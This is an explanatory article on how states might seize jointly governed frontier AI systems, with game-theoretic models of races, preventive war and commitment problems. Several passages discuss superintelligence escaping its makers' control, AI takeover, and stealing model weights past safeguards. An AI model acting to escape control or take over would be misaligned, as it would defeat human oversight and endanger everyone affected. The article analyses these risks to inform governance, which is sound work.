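# Seizing a shared AI system: how international cooperation breaks down under competition

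## What a shared AI system is and what seizing it would mean

A shared AI system is one that several countries own, govern or depend on together. The idea matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Few organisations can build one, and most of those are in the United States or China. Other countries buy access to a foreign model, look for partners to build one with, or go without. The United States and China, meanwhile, watch each other's progress with some alarm. Researchers have proposed sharing as a way to give other countries access and ease the tension between the two leaders, but one partner might later take the system for itself.

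Seizure means one state taking sole control of a shared system, by legal order, by force or by copying it. Much of the writing on the subject concerns two kinds of AI that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do nearly all the economically useful work that people do, at lower cost. Superintelligence would far outperform people at every mental task. A state that expects either of them soon has much more to gain from seizing a shared system, and more to fear from another state seizing it, than a state that regards AI as useful software.

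No group of states jointly governs a frontier system today. Joint ownership and joint inspection exist only in drafts and scenarios, but depending on another country's company is already common in business.

### Three kinds of sharing

Under joint ownership, several governments would pay for one AI project and vote on what it does. Several designs have been proposed, but none has been built. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. Some writers instead want a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership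 of allied governments and companies.

Foreign governments and businesses can come to rely on a company's AI system without a treaty, because the company can train a model in its home country and rent out access over the internet. The host state, meaning the country whose territory or law covers the computers and the developer, can then reach the system in ways that foreign users cannot. In June 2026, for instance, the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses that episode and argues that the contest is over custody of the model, its release and access to it, more than over who owns the company's shares.

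Under joint inspection, each country keeps its own companies and machines and lets the other inspect them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters, the United States and China do this. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, the two governments move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each sends auditors to check how the other's chips are being used. Existing companies keep training models there, up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

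In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a stricter US–Chinese agreement that would stop all AI training above a set scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (high-end AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips inside. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

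Both plans rely on verification, the means by which one side checks that another keeps an agreement. Some of it is simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, which states could start doing immediately if they let each other in. This is sharing only in a limited sense, since neither country owns any part of the other's machines, but each has a say in what runs on them and relies on the other's restraint.

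### What control consists of

Controlling a frontier model requires several things. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them and enough computers can run it. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Someone also has to supply the electricity, and skilled staff have to keep the system working and build its successor. Legal authority is the power to give these suppliers and staff orders that courts and police will enforce. Keys are the codes that decrypt the weights or shut the machines down.

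The entries for the jointly owned project below follow Forethought's draft; other designs would divide things differently.

| Part of control | Jointly owned project | Company model that others depend on | National data centres under joint inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Founding members, each with an encrypted part | The company | Each country's own companies |
| Compute | Half on US territory, half in other founding members | The company and its cloud providers | Each country, with foreign inspectors on site |
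| Staff | The company or companies under contract | The company | Each country's own companies |
| Electricity | Suppliers in each country with a data centre | Suppliers in the host state | Suppliers in each country |
| Legal authority | A board that votes by financial stake (52% for the US), alongside each host state's own law | The host state | Each host state, within the limits of the agreement |
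| Keys | Two-thirds of founding members must agree to decrypt; leaders of all of them have access to kill switches | The company | Each country's own companies; foreign auditors check the monitoring equipment |

The state that hosts the data centres controls their electricity and has legal authority over them. Its police can enter the buildings and its government can order the power cut, however a treaty assigns votes. Forethought includes the kill switches and the divided weights to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. A country that only rents access to a company's model has no entry in the table because it holds just a contract.

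The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have leverage because they supply equipment or parts essential to making advanced chips. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to withhold these supplies, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. It considers many such threats unlikely today but more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. Withholding supplies would take time to have an effect, because chips that a host state has already installed would keep running.

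### Three routes to sole control

A legal order is the quietest way to seize a shared system. The host state instructs the developer to serve it alone, and it needs no soldiers because the staff and buildings are already under its law. The state may also be able to take control gradually, without a single dramatic order. The Cairo Review predicts that control in the United States will tighten in stages, starting with mandatory reporting and testing, then government permission for certain training runs and releases, and then the absorption of the companies into classified and defence work. Nationalisation would come only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. In China the government already steers companies through licensing, procurement and the allocation of compute, so formal expropriation would probably come last there too. Foreign countries that depend on the model might never be able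 to tell exactly when they lost it.

Physical takeover means occupying the data centres or locking out the foreigners who share them. A host state could do this with just a police cordon, while anyone else would have to launch an armed attack on another country's soil. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that a government which saw one of its companies becoming extremely powerful could take it by force, or threaten to. Under joint inspection, each state already holds the machines on its own territory, so a takeover amounts to expelling the inspectors. The other side can no longer inspect the system but keeps its own machines.

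Copying means obtaining the weights, through hackers, spies or a disloyal employee, and running them on one's own computers. Unlike the other two routes and most seizures in history, copying leaves the other partners with what they had, because the weights are a file and they still have theirs. A state that takes a canal, by contrast, deprives everyone else of it.

Copying the system does not by itself give anyone sole control. A partner that steals a copy can run it without permission if it has the chips, but its former partners can keep using and improving the original. To gain sole control, it must also disable their copy or develop the technology faster than they do. A host state that takes over the system by order or by force may not keep it to itself either, because a rival with a spy on site may soon have the model too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,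 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

Copying is also hard to undo, because a government cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, whereas everyone can see when it hands back a canal. A kill switch in the original data centre does not affect copies running elsewhere. Designers of shared systems therefore put much of their effort into keeping the weights from leaving the data centre. In the whitesites that Astral Codex Ten describes, the outgoing connections are so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage drives.

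### Why a state would try it

The most obvious motive for seizing a shared AI system is to gain a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first project to build superintelligence might get one. It might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed, though they call these examples speculative. The argument depends on AI progress being very fast, continuing for a long time and staying concentrated in one project. If competitors catch up within months, there is far less to gain.

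A state with no wish to dominate anyone might still seize a shared system for fear that another state will seize it first. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, and that even unfounded fears of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They doubt that such a war is likely now, because most leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over its data centres. There would be less reason for doubt if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Taking over a data centre at home is also a much smaller step than bombing one abroad, so the reasons for doubting preventive war apply less strongly to preventive seizure.

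The weaker countries' motive is fear of being shut out. Forethought argues that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it and little share in its benefits, and at worst would lose all power over their own future. MacAskill and Hadshar say that excluded countries might steal weights or strike data centres. A government acting out of this fear wants a secure share, so granting it one may remove the motive, but a government bent on domination would be satisfied only with the whole system.

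Domestic pressure could also push a government towards a seizure that its own strategists thought unwise. Donald Trump, who has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", will find it awkward to defend an arrangement in which nobody wins. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the American talk of a race with China to lobbying by the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

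### The basic games

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose states A and B share a system. Each can cooperate by leaving it shared, or defect by breaking the agreement or racing while the other holds back. In each cell, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
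|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even if A were certain that B would cooperate, A would still do better by seizing the system.

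The game changes if the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a partner who cooperates, falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because a state that rushed ahead alone would run a serious risk of losing control of the AI. A now prefers to cooperate if B cooperates (3 rather than 2), but still prefers to defect if B defects (1 rather than 0). This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does but fears cooperating alone.

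Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3*p* to A on average, and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A should cooperate only if *p* is greater than 1/2. If cooperating alone were a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 0, *p* would have to be greater than 6/7. Cooperation can thus fail almost as easily in a trust dilemma as in a prisoner's dilemma when misplaced trust would do great harm. Inspectors who raise *p* may be enough to save cooperation in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone must also change the payoffs, for example by punishing the defector.

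Researchers disagree about which game describes the race between states. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, because a race would endanger the racers themselves. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The payoffs also depend on how the system is seized. If one partner only copies the weights, the other still has a working model, so its payoff is higher than the 0 in the table, and the copier, without a monopoly, may gain less than 5.

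A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. The Cairo Review argues that one is already forming, as Chinese analysts view American companies' intelligence work as militarisation and American analysts view Chinese state steering the same way.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. More patient states have higher discount factors. At 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now. A patient state has more reason to leave a system shared, since it gives more weight to the future cooperation it would lose by seizing the system.

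Two states face a commitment problem when they cannot bind their future selves to a bargain that both would accept now. Friedman raises this objection to the whitesites in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that inspectors can help establish that a state has broken the agreement, but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting it once technology, leaders and relative power have changed.

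## The case that shared control breaks down

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they play repeatedly, because a player that defects today can expect its partner to retaliate tomorrow. Governments that share an AI system would also deal with each other repeatedly. Pessimists about shared control accept the general result but deny that it applies to a system that could give its holder a decisive advantage, because the threat of retaliation does not deter a state from seizing the system if the other states could no longer retaliate afterward.

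### When patience stops protecting cooperation

Take the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma: R = 3 (reward) for joint cooperation, P = 1 (punishment) for joint defection and T = 5 (temptation) for defecting alone. Suppose the game now repeats with no fixed end, and each state cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Write δ for the discount factor. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, so lasting cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

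δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A state with a discount factor of 0.9 values cooperation at 30 and defection at 14. A less patient state, with a discount factor of 0.4, values cooperation at 5 and defection at about 5.7, so it defects. By this calculation, a shared system is safest among patient partners.

Now let one state attempt a grab that would end the game if it worked. The attempt costs *c* in the current period. With probability *q* it succeeds and yields W in every later period, and otherwise the state gets nothing from then on. The grab is worth −*c* + δ*q*W/(1 − δ), against R/(1 − δ) for cooperating, so it pays when

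δ > (R + *c*)/(*q*W + *c*).

With R = 3, *c* = 4, *q* = 0.5 and W = 10, the threshold is 7/9, or about 0.78, and this time a state grabs if its discount factor is above the threshold. At 0.7, cooperating is worth 10 and grabbing about 7.7. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and grabbing 41. Grabbing brings a loss now and a possible prize later, so the gamble looks better the more a government cares about the future. A government that could choose between ordinary cheating and an all-out grab would cheat if its discount factor were below 0.5 and grab if it were above 0.78, so only moderately patient governments would be reliable partners.

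The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. But economists who study conflict have found the same reversal in fuller models. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that war can be rational even when neither side misjudges the other. A peaceful settlement divides what is available today, but it also gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. If gaining an advantage over the opponent now makes it easier to gain more later, the rewards of fighting build on each other. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, developed a version with no final period, in which adversaries who cannot enforce long-term contracts on arms may fail to keep even short-term ones.

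The chance of success, *q*, also depends on what each side does beforehand. According to *Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), economists most often use a formula in which a side with arms G₁ defeats an opponent with arms G₂ with probability G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ). The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A side with twice its opponent's arms wins 67% of the time if *m* is 1 and 89% of the time if *m* is 3. Partners in a shared system would thus have a reason to prepare for seizure even while they cooperated, and preparing would also improve their bargaining position. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from real conflicts, so any value assigned to *q* is a guess.

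In Skaperdas (1992), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, people with no property rights divide their effort between producing things and coercing each other. They do not always fight, even if they deal with each other only once. One party may dominate another while both cooperate, and, other things being equal, the party with the more productive resources has less power. An AI system might therefore remain formally shared while one partner took most of the benefit. The other partners might accept this because open conflict would leave them even worse off.

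### The gunslingers' problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states fight when war is costly and some bargain must exist that both would prefer. One of its explanations uses the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated interaction does not help, however long the future, because strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, depend on being able to retaliate, and a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may be dead.

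Between states, the equivalent of a shot in the back is a large advantage from attacking first. Suppose a state would win 70% of the wars it started and 30% of the wars its rival started. By Fearon's condition, no peaceful division of the stakes can enforce itself if the gap between those chances, here 0.4, is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the stakes. The shares that the two states would need to keep them from attacking would then add up to more than the whole.

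Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often caused wars by themselves. He thought they more plausibly make other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology before that summer, and they worried about the first-strike advantage only late in the crisis. His doubt partly applies to AI. States have lived with powerful AI models without attacking each other over them, but they have not yet lived with a system that either side expected to settle their rivalry permanently.

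### Why a weakening state may strike now

A state can also have reason to attack when surprise offers no advantage. If it expects to grow weaker, it may fight while its chances are good. Political scientists call this preventive war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not a war of conquest.

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1 each period. A makes a demand, and B can accept it or go to war. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.5, but with probability 0.8 from the next period onwards. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9 and that each side loses 1 by fighting, as much as the whole stake for one period.

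If B fights now, it can expect 0.5/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 4. If it waits, A will use its new strength to demand 0.9 of the stake in every later period, which leaves B just willing to accept. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, B gets only 1 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.9. B attacks. Yet an equal split in every period would have been worth 5 to each of them, whereas war is worth 4 to each. A would gladly promise that split today, but once A is stronger, nothing will hold it to the promise. In general B attacks if

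δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*ᴮ(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and *c*ᴮ is B's cost of war.

In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A, not because it expects A to attack later. It does so even though both states know the odds, the costs and each other's aims, and both would like to avoid the war. Friedman's objection to the whitesites, that inspectors cannot hold a state to a bargain once power has shifted, follows the same logic.

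Better information can make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him, and they moved towards war. A government might react in the same way if its inspectors reported that a partner was close to a decisive breakthrough.

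Powell also worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. He assumed that war destroys a fraction *d* of the stakes. For very patient states, war follows if the shift Δ in the chance of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys 20% of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the shift must exceed 50 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. The shift must also be fast. A state that rises slowly can satisfy its rival in each period with concessions from what it has at the time, but one that rises suddenly would have to promise future concessions that it would no longer need to make once it was stronger.

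Under Powell's condition, a nuclear war over AI looks irrational, but a police raid on a data centre looks tempting. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than half of what they wanted. A host state that locked out its partners might destroy only 5% of the system's value, so an expected shift in power of about 5 percentage points would justify the seizure. This assumes the partners would not retaliate in a more damaging way, such as by cutting off chip-making equipment or going to war. The losses from any such retaliation should be included in *d*.

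Another difficulty is that the AI system would itself be a source of power. Fearon writes that in 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A state asked to give a partner wider access to a shared model, or to let it host more of the computers, would likewise worry about what the partner would ask for next.

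Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that such concessions do not lead to war if each small one shifts the balance of power only slightly. One state gives ground gradually instead. War requires a jump in the balance of power, such as losing a mountain pass might cause. In Powell's version the jump must again be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which he thought less plausible for territory. Access to an AI system might be easy to divide into small steps if its value grew with the hours of computing each partner received. If the value lay in the weights, or in being first to reach a certain capability, the steps would be large.

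A rising state can sometimes remove the danger by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too, as an example of this. Powell adds another cause of war, which does not require a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if it expects that deterring an attack forever would consume more resources than eliminating the threat once. Partners in a shared AI system would have to pay for guards, inspectors and military readiness for as long as the system existed, and one of them might become unwilling to keep paying.

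Fearon and Powell wrote about armies and territory, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. History gives some reason for caution about that conclusion. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and a Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Yet they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and Fearon thinks their fear made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

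### Racing when everyone shares the danger

In the outcomes discussed so far, the winner prospers and only the loser suffers. Many researchers think that a hastily built superintelligence could escape its makers' control and ruin both. Two models suggest that even so large a danger may not restrain everyone.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 race model, teams compete to build a powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises their argument as a "race to the precipice", in which competition pushes states or companies to sacrifice safety for speed. The number of teams, the enmity between them and what they know about each other's progress all matter in such a race.

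A simplified example shows how each can matter, using numbers that do not come from their paper. A careful team builds an AI that is safe with probability 0.9. A team that cuts corners overtakes every careful rival, but its AI is safe with probability only 0.6. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 minus its enmity, where enmity is a number between 0 and 1.

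Suppose one of two teams knows it is behind. With enmity of 0.2, letting a careful rival win is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than the 0.6 from cutting corners, so the team stays careful. With enmity of 0.5, letting the rival win is worth only 0.45, so the team cuts corners. The leader can work this out and cuts corners too, to stay ahead. The risk of disaster rises from 10% to 40%.

If enmity stays at 0.5 but neither team knows who is ahead, a careful team facing a careful rival has an even chance of winning, and its payoff averages 0.675. Cutting corners would still give it 0.6, so both teams can remain careful as long as each expects the other to. In this example, the race is safer when neither team knows who is ahead, so making it transparent would not calm it. With four equally placed teams, however, a careful team has only a one in four chance of being ahead. Its payoff falls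 to about 0.56, and it cuts corners even without knowing who is ahead.

Tan's model builds on this work, according to Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. It has two states racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the economic value of the AGI and *I* is the cost of deploying it. With probability π the AGI behaves as its makers intend, and the follower receives a share S of the value. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs are

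leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − *I*

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a state compares the two. The state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than *I*/((1 − 2S)π), however large the damage. Leading is better than a payoff of zero only if V is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which depends on the damage. Tan calls the values of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each state rushes to deploy an AI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

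In one case, the winner gets everything (S = 0), the value is V = 20, the deployment cost is *I* = 8, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe (π = 0.8).

| Damage to each state, D | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Leading beats following if V exceeds | Leading beats zero if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 | 10 | 35 |
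| 200 | −32 | −40 | 8 | 10 | 60 |

With D at 100, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both want to lead. Doubling the damage makes both far worse off but leaves the advantage of leading at 8. The suicide region grows from AGI values between 10 and 35 to values between 10 and 60. A planner who cared about both states would count the damage twice, so with D at 100 they would wait until the AGI was worth 60.

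If the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever there is any chance of any damage. If the follower gets a share, Kapelko shows that the damage must exceed *I*S/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). With a quarter of the value going to the follower and the other numbers unchanged, that is 20. (Tan prints a different condition, which does not follow from the paper's own thresholds.)

Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. If neither state launches a nuclear first strike, they avoid war, so the damage from war counts only against attacking. More destructive weapons then make a first strike less attractive. With the numbers in the table, the threshold would be 35 instead of 10 when D is 100, and 60 when D is 200. In the AGI race, the follower also suffers any catastrophe the leader causes, so waiting offers no protection.

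The race gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose A believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8, but B's with probability only 0.6. With D at 100, A's expected loss from following rises from 20 to 40, and the advantage of leading rises from 8 to 28. A would rather lead even if the AGI had no economic value, to keep B from deploying first. Greater danger now increases the pressure to race, because A thinks it is saving the world from B. Tan sees this motive in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building AI partly by pointing to the shortcomings of those who would otherwise build it.

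In Tan's account, monitoring helps for only part of the race. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leading state can take its time. When they report that the rival is close, the slower state may deploy an unsafe system at once to avoid losing everything. Tan argues that voluntary pauses are also unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

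The model describes two separate projects, whereas a shared system starts as one. It applies to seizure if the state that takes over the system then pushes it past the agreed limits, and if every partner expects another to do so first. The mathematics is simpler than the paper's description of a continuous-time game might suggest. Tan includes an equation for the random growth of AGI's value but notes that the thresholds come only from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumption that somebody will deploy.

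### The assumptions that carry the argument

The case that shared control breaks down depends on the winner keeping its lead. In the earlier example, for a state with a discount factor of 0.9, seizing the system was worth 41 and cooperating was worth 30. If the winner had a 4% chance in each later period of losing its lead for good, and got nothing afterwards, seizing the system would be worth only about 29. Even a small chance of a rival catching up can therefore make cooperation the better choice, and how long a lead in AI would last is one of the main points in dispute.

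The same state also needs better than a 38% chance of winning for seizing the system to beat cooperating. Copying the weights may not give it anything close to that chance, because its former partners would still have theirs. But if the state expects cooperation to collapse anyway and leave it with 1 per period instead of 3, a chance of about 16% is enough. Pessimists can therefore accept that seizure would probably fail and still predict that a government afraid of such a collapse would try it.

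No promise can be binding, either. In Tan's model, the result would be peaceful if the follower could count on a large enough share of the prize, about 42% in the worked case with D at 100. But the winner would have to hand over that share after gaining the power to refuse, which is the kind of promise Fearon's rising state cannot make. Tan also suggests that each state deposit collateral with an independent custodian and forfeit it for deploying an uncertified system. Full deterrence would require collateral worth twice the cost of the catastrophe, more than any state could pay, though Tan thinks smaller sums would help. Kapelko objects that such schemes need an authority with power over the racers, and proposes a voluntary go-between instead. It would arrange deals between AI developers and spend its fees on safety research. Kapelko concedes that this could backfire if the research also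 made AI more capable.

The last assumption is that a state's own restraint does not reduce the danger. Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before a race begins, found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that once a race is under way, a state must treat its rival's deployment as given. In the worked case, where D is 100, a state loses 12 if it leads and 20 if it follows, but neither state loses anything if neither deploys. A state that believes its rival will deploy regardless should therefore race. If its restraint would lead the rival to hold back too, the game is a trust dilemma and racing is self-defeating, because the state is choosing between losing 12 and losing nothing.

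## The case that racing defeats itself

Some researchers think governments face a choice between a ruinous race and mutual restraint. They accept that superintelligence would be an enormous prize, but they think states that understood the danger of racing for it would prefer to hold back together, out of self-interest alone.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

Advocates of an American race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also believe that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman defend neither belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should want to avoid a race.

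A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the United States finished the system, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. Its rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because rivals who can no longer keep pace by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

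A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its maker if it escaped, though they do not estimate how likely a loss of control is. One state could gain such a large lead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to work out how to control it. Even a system that obeyed its makers would make a coup much easier, because it would give a handful of officials or executives the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its enemies.

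Katzke and Futerman express these dangers as payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma in which cooperation requires little trust. By the same calculation as in the earlier trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could keep the peace even if they were far from perfect.

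The low threshold depends on racing being almost as bad as falling behind alone. If falling behind were worth −20 instead of 0, as it might well be to a government that puts survival first, the threshold would rise to about 72%. In another of their examples, the threshold is much higher. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and waiting a 20% risk, so it builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back.

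### Which premise makes it a trust dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and change one payoff at a time until it becomes a trust dilemma. The last column of the table, which follows from the payoffs, shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice.

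| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty gives only a tie |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Over 33% |
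| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Over 11% |

The dangers include AI takeover, deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical safety research directly addresses only takeover. A race would also hamper that research. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it in their work before the next replaced it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, because each side still gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does.

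They next question how much winning is worth. A winner might need to be many generations ahead to dominate anyone, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the weights or sabotaging the data centres. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race.

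Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a trust dilemma only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that cooperating states could share safety research, set common rules and lower the risk of war, but they leave aside how likely that much cooperation is. They could also have produced a trust dilemma without this bonus by lowering the payoff for racing alone to 2, since a lone racer can cause a disaster too. That would give the same payoffs as the earlier trust dilemma, in which a state needs more than 50% confidence that its rival will hold back. They warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. The order is enough to identify the game, but how much trust the game requires depends on the numbers.

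### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) calculates the payoffs from a formula. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

Two states each decide whether to pause or race. Four quantities determine what they do:

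- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than any victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

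In the model, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a state that raced wins. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe, but it can still win, so a joint pause is a slower, safe contest rather than a permanent ban.

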